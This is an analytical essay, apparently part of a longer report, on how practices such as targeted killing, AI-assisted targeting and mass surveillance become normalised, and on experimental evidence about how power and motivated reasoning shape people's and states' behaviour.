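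Recent events challenge the expectation that the change would remain limited. In *Membership has its Privileges*, Keating (2022) expected states to tolerate the killing of militants but continue to protect one another's officials. The United States had already killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?*, Duroy and Trenta (2026) write that neither country had directly killed a sitting head of state before, and that both justified the killing by Khamenei's record rather than by a credible legal argument.

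Duroy and Trenta attribute this to gradual normalisation, in which each muted reaction made the next killing easier. Khamenei did not fit the category that American lawyers had built, which was for terrorists beyond the reach of arrest, and the reasons that had persuaded Powell and Tenet in 2001 do not cover his case either. A defender of the strike could reply that it opened a war and that the commander of an enemy's armed forces can be a lawful target in war. But the later extension still looks more like value drift than the original decision does, unless its defenders can point to new evidence that justified it.

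### Why precision raised the standard for sparing civilians

In the Second World War, Allied air forces firebombed whole cities. By 2013, Obama's rules for strikes outside war zones required near-certainty that no civilian would be injured or killed. The law of war does not require near-certainty, but it becomes stricter as weapons improve. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian deaths, including in their choice of weapons. The United States never ratified it but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. An army with guided bombs can feasibly avoid damage that an army without them could not. Military lawyers still disagree about whether an army that owns precision weapons must always use them in cities.

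The public seems to reason similarly. *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh 2013) argues that people tolerate fewer civilian deaths when a weapon is precise, because they adjust their expectations to the weapon. Two experiments produced results consistent with this. In another experiment by Walsh, described in Lawfare, 1,248 Americans recruited online each read a randomly assigned, hypothetical news story. The experiment tested how the use of drones, the chance of success and the likelihood of civilian deaths affected support for an attack. Because the stories were assigned at random, differences in support can be attributed to them. But volunteers recruited online may not represent the country, and disapproving of an invented strike has no consequences for them.

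Six experiments by a researcher named Roblin, covered by Inkstick, suggest why precision might have this effect. Support for using force fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. People can blame chance when an unguided bomb hits a house, but if a guided missile hits it, they are more likely to think that someone chose the house or should have known who was inside.

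In *Humane* (2021), the historian Samuel Moyn argues that by making war less cruel, the United States made it easier to continue. Lawyers and activists who had once opposed wars came to argue about how to fight them, and a public that saw fewer atrocities had less reason to demand peace. On this account, the stricter standard for civilians helped sustain the looser standard for killing suspects. The drone campaign is consistent with this, since officials defended it by stressing how few bystanders it killed.

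But drones spare the attacker's own troops as well as foreign civilians, and voters may care more about the troops. P. W. Singer, an analyst of military technology whom Walsh quotes, thinks drones appeal most because nobody has to send someone's son or daughter into danger. Several experiments have found that people support a conflict more if it is fought with drones. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) warns that this effect may be exaggerated. Leaders may choose drones for conflicts in which ground troops would be in most danger, so people who read about a drone strike may be imagining a different conflict from people who read about a ground raid. Moyn's argument remains plausible, but a test of it would have to vary civilian deaths while holding American deaths constant, and measure whether people tolerate a longer war.

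### When AI helps to choose the target

AI targeting has followed a similar path. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses AI to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video and satellite images. Google left the project in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took over. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the military was using Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, which killed two farm workers and maimed a third. Maven's role in the attack became public only in 2026.

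By then the exception had become policy. In March 2026, the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven Smart System a "program of record", which gives it a long-term place in the defence budget. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Maven is also classed as "decision support". Pentagon Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, according to a Congressional Research Service report on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Maven falls outside that definition because it recommends targets to people. Unlike "targeted killing", the "decision support" label describes a real difference, but it also leaves Maven under looser rules.

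Pentagon policy still required humans to select every target in March 2026, according to Defense One (2026). It is less clear what a human must do before approving a target, because Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining how much is appropriate. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in 2026. His memorandum called for rigorous oversight but did not specify who would provide it (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

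A rule that a human must approve each target can stay the same while the review each target gets becomes much shorter. According to the trade publication Tech Brew, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military said that one Israeli system could generate about 100 targets a day in Gaza, up from about 50 a year. Suppose that five officers must approve every target, and that they work eight hours a day, 250 days a year. With 50 targets a year, they can spend 200 hours of work on each. With 100 a day, they can spend 24 minutes.

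The Pentagon says that AI improves this judgment. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Stanley (2026) credited Maven's designers with studying how people decide under pressure and building tools to amplify their judgment. The evidence on accuracy is mixed at best. In US military tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time as of 2024, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, though the software may have improved since. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, and found no sign that the system had reduced it. But the Trump administration had loosened its rules for strikes there earlier in 2017, and the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so nobody outside the government can separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules.

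The most disputed case is a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war, which killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base but had been fenced off from it for about a decade. Defense One sees the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting run faster than people can check it. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), sources blamed people working with outdated information. Both explanations could be true, because a reviewer in a hurry is less likely to compare an old satellite image with a new one.

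A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July would set stricter rules, requiring human oversight of any intentionally lethal use of AI weapons. For five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The second requirement is more useful because it specifies what the human has to do. At a hearing in September, witnesses told Congress that human approval alone might not be enough to keep people in control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

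The United States publicly embraced the killing of Khamenei, the kind of act that earlier administrations had denied or described as an accident. When asked about the school strike, which happened the same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "we never target civilians". Five months later the Pentagon had still not accepted responsibility, according to Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties. Governments tend to hide or deny what they expect others to condemn. Precision weapons had helped to weaken the norm against assassination, while raising expectations that states must spare civilians.

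## How mass surveillance became routine for states

Mass surveillance, like targeted killing, has usually begun in secret and become official later. But it also reaches the government's own voters, because agencies that collect communications in bulk pick up those of citizens too. It tends to become routine through a loop:

1. A way of watching people becomes cheap.
2. An emergency persuades officials, and often the public, to permit it.
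3. An agency builds staff and procedures around it and comes to depend on the results.
4. Lawmakers and courts fit the law to what the agency already does.
5. Citizens get used to it and expect less privacy, so the next technique meets less resistance.

The evidence is good for the steps that involve agencies and lawmakers, and much weaker for the claim that citizens adjust.

Tracking people has become much cheaper. Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2014 that following a suspect with a team of five cars cost police $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker left on a car for 28 days cost 36 cents an hour. Four weeks of round-the-clock tracking would therefore cost about $185,000 with the cars and $240 with GPS. Police needed a strong reason to spend the larger sum on following anyone, whatever the law allowed, but now that tracking is so cheap, little except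 the law limits it.

### How American law followed the practice

The United States went through an early version of the loop with telegrams. Military censors read international telegrams during the Second World War. After the war, the telegraph companies secretly agreed to keep giving the government copies, and they did so until 1975, during the Church Committee's investigation. The committee found that the government had long spied on Americans because of their political views rather than any real threat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

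Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government now had to convince a special court that the target was probably a foreign power or its agent. It had to do this separately for every target.

After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration began the bulk collection of communications in which one party was abroad and one had suspected links to terrorism. It bypassed the court set up under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) because it considered the Act's procedures too burdensome. The programme came to light in 2005, and the administration then asked the court to approve it. In January 2007 the court let the government decide which targets probably had terrorist links, but in May it again required the government to get its approval for each target.

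The administration complained to Congress of an "intelligence gap". Congress passed a temporary law in August 2007 that removed the requirement for targets abroad. In July 2008, within fourteen months of the court's attempt to restore the older rule, it added a longer-lasting version to FISA as Section 702.

Under Section 702, the court approves general procedures once a year instead of approving each target. Agencies can then order American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. If a target writes to an American, the agencies get that message too, and the FBI can later search the collection for Americans' messages without a warrant.

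The programme has grown steadily. The Director of National Intelligence's office estimated that it had about 89,000 targets in 2013. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) puts the number at 349,823 by 2025. The government says more than 60 per cent of the President's Daily Brief, a summary of the most important intelligence, relies on information from Section 702. A president who gave up the power would lose much of that information. This is a strong incentive to keep the power, even for officials who value privacy as much as the reformers of 1978 did.

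### Snowden and the partial rollback

In June 2013, journalists began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including who called whom and for how long. The government's privacy oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which these records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme.

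Congress voted to end it the following month. Phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA would need court approval to request those connected to a specific person or number. The agency suspended this smaller programme in 2019. It had cost about $100 million and led to only one significant investigation.

Snowden had also exposed how the NSA used Section 702, but Congress kept renewing that law. FBI staff improperly searched the data collected under it more than 278,000 times between 2020 and early 2022, according to the encyclopedia entry *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, says the FBI searched without good reason for the communications of protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to congressional campaigns, among others.

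The 2024 renewal tightened the rules for these searches. House Intelligence Committee Democrats, who support the programme, count more than 50 reforms. But Goitein (2026) told Congress that the same law let the government demand help from many more kinds of company. The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Goitein warns that the FBI failed to track all its searches, so the real number may be much higher.

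Each renewal of Section 702 has come with an expiry date, which gave critics a chance to press for changes in 2026. In *Keep Pushing*, Guariglia (2026) describes how lawmakers from both parties held out for a warrant requirement in April, so Congress passed a ten-day extension instead. By June, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), opposition from both parties had defeated another temporary extension. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

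Collection continued after the law lapsed. The court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, and such approvals remain in force after the law expires, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The Brennan Center calculates that this one will last until 17 March 2027. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators had urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would put the programme back under the president's own authority, as it was when it began after 2001.

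By early December, Congress had still not decided whether to restore the law. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, two leading Democrats on intelligence, want to renew it before newly elected members take their seats. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that one plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill.

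The debate over surveillance has shifted since 1978, when Congress required the government to persuade a judge about each target before listening. In 2026 Congress is arguing over whether the FBI needs a warrant to search for Americans in communications the government has already collected.

### Can the spread of a technology shrink a right?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have generally required a warrant when police intrude on an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable. *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (Kugler and Strahilevitz, 2017) recounts how many judges and scholars have worried that this test is circular. For example, if police began flying drones over private gardens and people stopped expecting privacy there, the flights would no longer count as searches, and police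 would not need a warrant.

In 1979, the Supreme Court considered an extreme case in which the government announced on television that it would enter any home without a warrant. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, and the Court said judges would have to ask how much privacy people ought to have. This lets judges protect privacy even when the government has lowered people's expectations of it, provided they notice that this has happened.

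In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal agents had conducted a search when they pointed a thermal camera at a house to detect a marijuana grower's lamps. The ruling relied partly on the device being "not in general public use", so the protection could weaken as such devices spread. Anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court instead treated the wide use of phones as a reason to protect their location data. Police had obtained a suspect's location records from phone companies, and the government argued that customers give up their privacy when they share data with a company. The Court disagreed, partly because people need a phone to take part in modern life.

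The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police had asked Google for data on every phone within 150 metres over an hour, and narrowed the list until Google named three people. Google's records could locate a phone to within about twenty metres, on average 720 times a day. The government argued that obtaining a short stretch of location data should not count as a search, but the Court held that it did.

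Macdonald (2026) points out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* that police can still obtain this kind of data with a valid warrant. Agencies also buy data about Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant. The campaign group EPIC (2026) warns that the government wants to use AI on both the purchased data and data collected under Section 702. Surveillance of Americans also became an issue in the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic. Until recently, an agency could read only as much as its analysts had time for. AI removes much of that limit, so agencies can read more of what they already collect.

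### What happened to public expectations

In *Has Technology Killed the Fourth Amendment?*, Kozinski and Nguyen call it conventional wisdom that technology makes people care less about privacy. Kugler and Strahilevitz tested one part of this idea, whether people's expectations follow the courts. In *Riley v. California* (June 2014), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was surprising, clear and widely reported, so if any decision could change expectations, this one should have.

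The researchers surveyed four separate samples of American adults: 700 people two weeks before the ruling, 751 a week after it, 1,399 a year later and 1,294 a year after that. Respondents said whether police needed a warrant for each of eight ways of searching an arrested person's phone, such as reading the latest text messages, and eight physical searches, such as opening a briefcase. Some also rated, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), whether other kinds of surveillance violated reasonable expectations of privacy.

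| Measure | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Physical searches thought to need a warrant | 48% | 50% | 47% | 48% |
| Facial recognition at a stadium violates privacy (1–5) | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.56 | 2.47 |
| Police remotely switching on a suspect's webcam violates privacy (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.02 | 3.87 | 3.75 |

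The ruling raised expectations of privacy for phones by six percentage points, and only among the 40 per cent of respondents who said they had heard of it. The effect had disappeared a year later. The public opinion that judges consult is therefore not just a product of their own rulings.

However, *Riley* gave people more privacy, and they might respond differently to losing privacy. Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge this and cannot rule out that people adjust over decades as they notice what police do. They doubt that this happens much, because most people never see a search. They also cite an older survey in which people still considered informants and access to bank records highly intrusive, although courts had allowed both for many years.

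The figures for facial recognition and webcams fit the loop better. Both came to seem slightly less intrusive over two years, even though the only major ruling on device searches in that period favoured privacy. Familiarity might explain the change, but many other things could too.

Jacobi and Jaeger (2025), in *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, likewise found that legal precedent and government action had little effect on what people considered reasonable, but other people's opinions had a large effect. Participants who learned that most people believed in a privacy right became more likely to believe in it themselves. Slides for an earlier version (2024) describe a sample of only 118 people recruited online, so the result needs replication. If it holds, citizens could come to accept surveillance because everyone around them seems to, without any ruling or announcement.

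The American programmes could grow without that acceptance. The Bush administration's programme ran for about four years before the public learned of it. Even afterwards, few people paid attention for long. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* suggests that the Snowden disclosures were probably the last time surveillance powers were a mainstream topic.

### Unrest and facial recognition in China

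Better data exist on whether demand for surveillance and the technology reinforce each other. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied this in China, where the ruling party puts great weight on preventing unrest. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public-security bodies.

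Beraja and colleagues found that local public-security agencies bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, mostly in the following quarter. This alone does not show that unrest caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for police. The results were similar when the researchers looked only at unrest predicted by local weather, which affects whether people gather in the streets but should otherwise have little effect on what police buy.

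The technology also seems to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually leads to unrest had less effect where the police had already built up more facial-recognition capacity. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from policing rather than from general wealth or technical skill. Agencies that bought more of the technology went on to hire fewer police staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. Replacing patrols with software in this way makes the practice harder to reverse.

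The firms that supplied Chinese police also benefited. Some won their first contract with a public-security agency in a place where unrest had recently been above the median. Within two years, such a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and some of these were for commercial customers. These firms also became three times as likely to start exporting, so other governments can buy what Chinese police paid to develop. Firms elsewhere have commercial reasons to enter the market too, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for surveillance that violates international norms.

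This version of the loop can happen without a change in final values. The Chinese Communist Party wanted to prevent unrest long before facial recognition existed, and the technology gave it a cheaper way to do so. We can't tell from the study whether officials came to want more control once they could have it. Beraja and colleagues infer the political motive from the timing of the contracts, and they caution that AI is not the main source of China's political stability.

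State demand can drive innovation in democracies too, as when American military research led to the internet. But a democracy also has people outside the agency who can say no to it.

### When governments gave surveillance up

Some governments have restricted a surveillance technology before their agencies depended on it. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, two years after the department had stopped testing it. Since February 2025, European Union law has barred police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes.

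Bans of this kind can be fragile, because a new emergency can restart the loop. New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 but allowed it for violent crimes in 2022, as murders rose. The *Washington Post* reported in 2025 that police there had been receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras despite the remaining limits, so practice had again gone beyond the law.

Reversing an established surveillance programme takes more than exposing it. Congress passed FISA in 1978 and cut back phone-record collection in 2015 after such programmes were exposed, but the revelations of 2005 led to a law that made warrantless collection effectively permanent. In 2015, by contrast, a court had ruled against the NSA, and the oversight board had found the phone records of little use. The law behind the programme was also about to expire, so Congress had to act to save the programme,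 and the NSA could not show what the country would lose without it.

Courts have been less consistent. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court restricted tracking that police had come to rely on, but still allowed it with a warrant. On Section 702, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a federal district court has become the first to require a warrant for searching the collection for Americans' messages. That case was still on appeal in March 2026, and CSIS's *Section 702* points out that the special FISA court has ruled four times that such a search raises no separate constitutional question. CSIS argues that the government does not need a warrant to read what it has already lawfully collected. If higher courts agree, the Constitution will limit the programme only at the point of collection.

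The people who gained protection in these reversals could vote or object in court, while foreigners abroad usually can do neither. Even the warrant requirement that campaigners want Congress to add to Section 702 would cover only searches for Americans' communications. The number of foreign targets nearly quadrupled between the Snowden disclosures and 2025, while Congress restricted the collection of Americans' phone records and the FBI's searches for Americans' messages.

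## What holding power does to people and to states

American officials gained armed drones and cheap surveillance while they were fighting al-Qaeda, so historians can't easily separate the effects of these new powers from those of al-Qaeda's attacks. Psychologists avoid this problem by giving power to some people at random and seeing whether they then behave differently from the other participants.

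### Experiments that hand out power

Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee proposed in *From Power to Action* (2003) that power makes people more ready to act, whatever the action. In their first experiment, 32 people came to a laboratory expecting to build a Lego model. The researchers made 13 of them managers, who would direct the work and divide a $15 bonus, and the other 19 subordinates. Before the building began, each person played one hand of blackjack on a computer, holding 16 points against a dealer showing a 10. Taking another card improves the odds in this position, but most professional players refuse it. Of the managers, 92 per cent took the card, compared with 58 per cent of the subordinates. Another 17 people, who had no role, behaved like the subordinates.

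In the other two experiments, people wrote about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. In one, those who remembered having power also divided lottery tickets between themselves and another participant, while the others only predicted how someone else would divide them. A fan was blowing at everyone as they did this, and 69 per cent of those who remembered having power moved it or switched it off, against 42 per cent of the others. In the last experiment, 155 business students shared a common fund. Some decided how much to take from it and others how much to give, up to 10 points a round. Those who remembered having power gave 5.4 points, against 3.8 for those who remembered being powerless, and took 7.2, against 6.3, though only the difference in giving was statistically significant on its own. Power seems to have made people less inhibited about acting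 on what they wanted, more than it changed what they wanted.

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues made 162 Swiss business students leaders and had them divide real money between themselves and followers in the same room. A leader could keep the default split, share more equally, or make an antisocial choice that gained the leader 50 points and cost the followers 60 in total. With one follower, 39 per cent of leaders made the antisocial choice. The figure was about 60 per cent with either three followers or a fourth option that paid the leader even more at the followers' expense, and 78 per cent with both.

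In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked all participants what a responsible leader would do, and only 3 per cent endorsed the antisocial choice. The researchers told participants this result, then had 168 leaders make fifteen decisions each. A random group of 72 gained two more followers after the fifth decision and the more lucrative option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial choice, 47 per cent of those with little power avoided it throughout the last ten decisions, compared with 19 per cent of those who had gained power. Leaders who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but gaining power changed their behaviour about as much as it changed other leaders' behaviour.

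Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but the payoffs allow a less dramatic reading. With one follower, the antisocial choice cut that person's payment from 70 points to 10. With three, it cut each payment only to 50, so taking the money looked less cruel. The new option tripled what the leader could gain. In the second experiment, antisocial choices rose sharply when leaders gained that option, but only slightly, and not quite significantly, when they gained followers. Someone who keeps a rule when breaking it would earn 50 points, then breaks it for 150, may have had the same values throughout.

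In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues varied the same two features of a leader's position and also measured moral reasoning. Having more options made leaders more self-interested but did not change their moral reasoning. Weaker evidence suggested that having more followers made their reasoning less principled, which would be closer to a real change of values.

DeCelles and colleagues (*Does power corrupt or enable?*, 2012) found that the effect of power depends on a person's moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to their view of themselves. In a survey of working adults and in a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity more self-interested and people with a strong one less so. It also made the first group less alert to the moral side of a decision and the second group more alert to it. Experiments by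 Lamprinakos and colleagues (2024), described on the website of SPSP, a society of social psychologists, likewise found that power could increase or reduce cheating, depending on the thoughts people already had about cheating.

If power amplifies the traits people already have, a leader who behaves worse after promotion may not have changed, because the earlier good behaviour came from constraints that the promotion removed. This idea is hard to reconcile with the Swiss experiment, in which honest leaders also got worse, although honesty and moral identity are different measures. The idea still suggests that choosing who holds power may matter as much as reminding them of their principles.

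### Which findings have held up

The broad theory behind this research has held up reasonably well. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) pooled 813 samples with almost 270,000 participants and found that power is associated with more attention to rewards and less inhibited behaviour, as Galinsky and colleagues had supposed. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that power was associated with more unethical behaviour, while status, the respect a person gets from others, was associated with less. But pooling studies can only partly correct for unpublished failed experiments.

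Some specific findings, however, have not held up when researchers tried to replicate them. In 2006, Galinsky and other researchers reported that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. The Many Labs 3 project found no evidence of this effect, according to FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. Other early experiments found that feeling powerful made people much better at golf and darts, but *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* concluded that power has little or no effect on motor performance.

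One reason may be that many of these experiments ask people to remember having power instead of giving them any. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* describes three preregistered studies that used this method or a similar one, and in two of them participants did not come to feel more powerful. Lammers and colleagues (2017) argue that the method works when the memory comes easily and may fail or backfire when it doesn't. That might be right, but it would still make the method unreliable, and Galinsky's result with the common fund depends on it, as does part of the result with the fan. The blackjack result has a different weakness, which is that it comes from 13 managers. The Swiss experiments are stronger because the leaders actually controlled other people's money.

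Even the claim that power makes people less generous is in doubt. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), which uses "state power" to mean a temporary experience of power, combined 106 results from about 14,900 people and found no overall effect on helping, sharing or cooperating. Power made people considerably more generous when others could see what they did. It seemed to make them less generous when nobody could see, but that effect fell just short of statistical significance. The comparison uses only 23 of the 106 results, and the published tables contain errors, since some effects lie outside their own confidence intervals. If the pattern is real, publishing what powerful people do would improve their behaviour more than appealing to their conscience.

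### How far students can stand in for executives

A student leader in the Swiss experiments held power for less than a morning and earned $59 on average in the longer experiment, while an executive may hold power for decades and earn millions. Holding power for longer could make its effects much larger, because people have time to surround themselves with subordinates who agree with them. But the effects could also be smaller for executives, because they answer to boards, courts and reporters, and most expect to deal with the same people again next year.

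Another limitation is that the experiments assign power at random to remove selection effects, whereas real organisations select their leaders. People who badly want power are more likely to seek it and perhaps to get it. A study of actual chief executives would therefore mix the effects of power with traits the executives already had, and the experiments cannot show how much those traits contribute.

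The safest lesson for a developer whose models suddenly become much more capable is that many people will break a standard they have just endorsed if they gain enough by doing so. In the Lausanne study, even among low-power leaders, more than half broke their own rule at least once. There is much less evidence that power changes what people want.

### Beliefs that follow wishes

Someone who wants to do something they consider wrong can keep their principle but come to believe that it doesn't apply. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need reasons that would look respectable to an outsider. They search their memory and the evidence for such reasons and stop once they have enough.

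In *Conveniently Upset*, Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015) found people doing this in a game played in pairs. One player, the allocator, divided a pot of tokens between the two. The other chose whether to sell the tokens at the normal price or at a lower price in return for a private side payment, in effect taking a bribe at the allocator's expense. The researchers let some allocators take a large share of their partner's tokens and others only a small share.

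The partners did not know which limit applied, so the limit could not affect how honest they were. Yet allocators who could take more did take more, and they were also more likely to believe that their partner would accept the bribe. That belief made it easier to feel that the partner deserved the loss.

The same thing could happen in the calculation from the first section, where a developer delays a release if the chance that the delay prevents an accident, multiplied by the damage, exceeds the loss from waiting. Suppose the developer puts the damage at 500 and the loss from waiting at 4, so it will delay if it thinks the chance is above 0.8 per cent. Its tests are compatible with anything from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, and the team is keen to launch. After some discussion the team settles on 0.7 per cent, which makes the expected damage 3.5, and the release goes ahead. Everyone involved would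 sincerely say that they care about accidents as much as ever.

The estimate and the meeting minutes record a change of beliefs, but they would be the same if the team had quietly come to care less about accidents. Asking people about their motives won't show which happened, because motivated reasoning also misleads the person doing it.

An organisation can arrive at convenient beliefs even if nobody in it distorts their own. Suppose ten analysts make honest estimates spread across that same range, and managers promote those whose estimates let projects proceed. Within a few years, the organisation's official estimate of the risk would fall. Staff leaving over safety would speed this up, although people who resign on principle also have a reason to believe the worst about their old employer.

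The allocators' bias was detectable because their beliefs varied with their opportunities when the evidence could not have changed. Outside a laboratory, a developer could approximate this test by having forecasters record their estimates before they know which estimate would permit a release. It could also show the same evidence to people with no stake in the answer. If the developer's risk estimates keep falling just before launches and the outsiders' estimates don't, its wishes are probably affecting its judgment.

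### Do a state's interests grow with its power?

States face the same temptations on a larger scale, and some scholars of international relations think that states' aims expand almost automatically as they grow stronger. Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, compares a state to a household that buys more of most things when its income rises, even if its tastes have not changed. A stronger state likewise seeks more territory, influence over its neighbours and say over the rules of trade, because it now has the means to get them.

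Zakaria (1998) tested a version of this on the United States in *From Wealth to Power*. The country was already rich by the 1870s but had expanded much less than its wealth would suggest. Secretary of State William Seward bought Alaska in 1867, but Congress blocked other plans, and in 1870 the Senate rejected a treaty to annex Santo Domingo, today's Dominican Republic. Zakaria argues that the government was too weak to make use of the nation's strength. Once presidents had more money, officials and authority over Congress, they used them to expand abroad. In 1898, the United States annexed Hawaii and took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines from Spain.

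Zakaria also found that American leaders tended to pursue expansion when the country was safe, which counts against the view that states expand mainly out of fear. The distinction between a nation's resources and the part of those resources its government can use also applies to AI, since a country may have the best developers without its government controlling what they build.

In Gilpin's account, a growing state need not acquire new final values. It may have always wanted security and prosperity, but as it grows it considers more things necessary for them. The effect on a smaller neighbour may be much the same as if the state's final values had changed.

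The main objection is that capability does not determine intention. Wendt (1995), in *Constructing International Politics*, observed that 500 British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones would. How a state uses power depends on whom it regards as a friend and what kind of state it thinks it is. West Germany and Japan both became rich after 1945 without trying to recover their empires or building nuclear weapons.

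Both countries had lost a war, hosted American troops and relied on American protection, so they had less need of armed strength and less freedom to acquire it. A defender of Gilpin can cite these constraints, but if theorists may cite a constraint whenever a strong state holds back, they can explain any outcome, which makes the theory hard to test. A better test would compare the same state before and after a large jump in power that historians can date.

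### What the bomb changed in British policy

Nuclear weapons come closest to providing that. Ten states have built them, and each went from having none to having a weapon that could destroy a city. Bell (2015), in *Beyond Emboldenment*, complains that scholars usually ask only whether the bomb makes states bolder, and separates six ways in which acquiring it can change behaviour:

- Aggression: pressing harder in disputes the state already has.
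- Expansion: taking up new and wider goals.
- Independence: acting without an ally's support, or against its wishes.
- Bolstering: doing more to support and protect allies.
- Steadfastness: refusing to back down when another state challenges it.
- Compromise: accepting less in an existing dispute, because the state feels more secure.

Only expansion is clearly a change in what the state wants. The others are mostly new ways of pursuing what it already wanted, although each could become a goal in itself. For example, a government that starts acting alone because it can may come to value its independence for its own sake.

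Bell tested the list on Britain, which exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1952 but lacked bombers that could deliver one to a distant target until about 1955. Bell found that British policy shifted once Britain had a weapon it could use. If becoming a nuclear power had mattered mainly for prestige, the shift should have come after the 1952 test. With a usable weapon, Britain became more steadfast and more independent of the United States, and did more to bolster its junior allies. It did not become more aggressive, expand its goals or become more willing to compromise.

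In the Middle East, Britain's willingness to act without American support grew more than its ability to do so successfully. When Iran nationalised its British-owned oil industry in 1951, British ministers considered using force but dropped the idea after Washington opposed it. When Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, Britain invaded with France and Israel without telling the Americans, but American financial pressure soon forced it to withdraw.

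The contrast may also reflect who was in charge, since a Labour government decided against using force in Iran and a Conservative one invaded Egypt. But the change of government can't fully explain it, because Anthony Eden, the prime minister who ordered the invasion, had agreed as foreign secretary in 1954 to withdraw British troops from the canal zone. Eden was also angrier by 1956, and believed that the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was a new Mussolini. One country's history isn't enough to cleanly separate the effect of the bomb from that of other events between 1951 and 1956.

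*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) offers some further statistical support for Gilpin's view. It compared pairs of states with and without nuclear weapons, and found that pairs in which only one side had them were more prone to low-level conflict, though not to war. This was apparently because nuclear states widened their interests after acquiring them, and so came into dispute with countries they had previously left alone.

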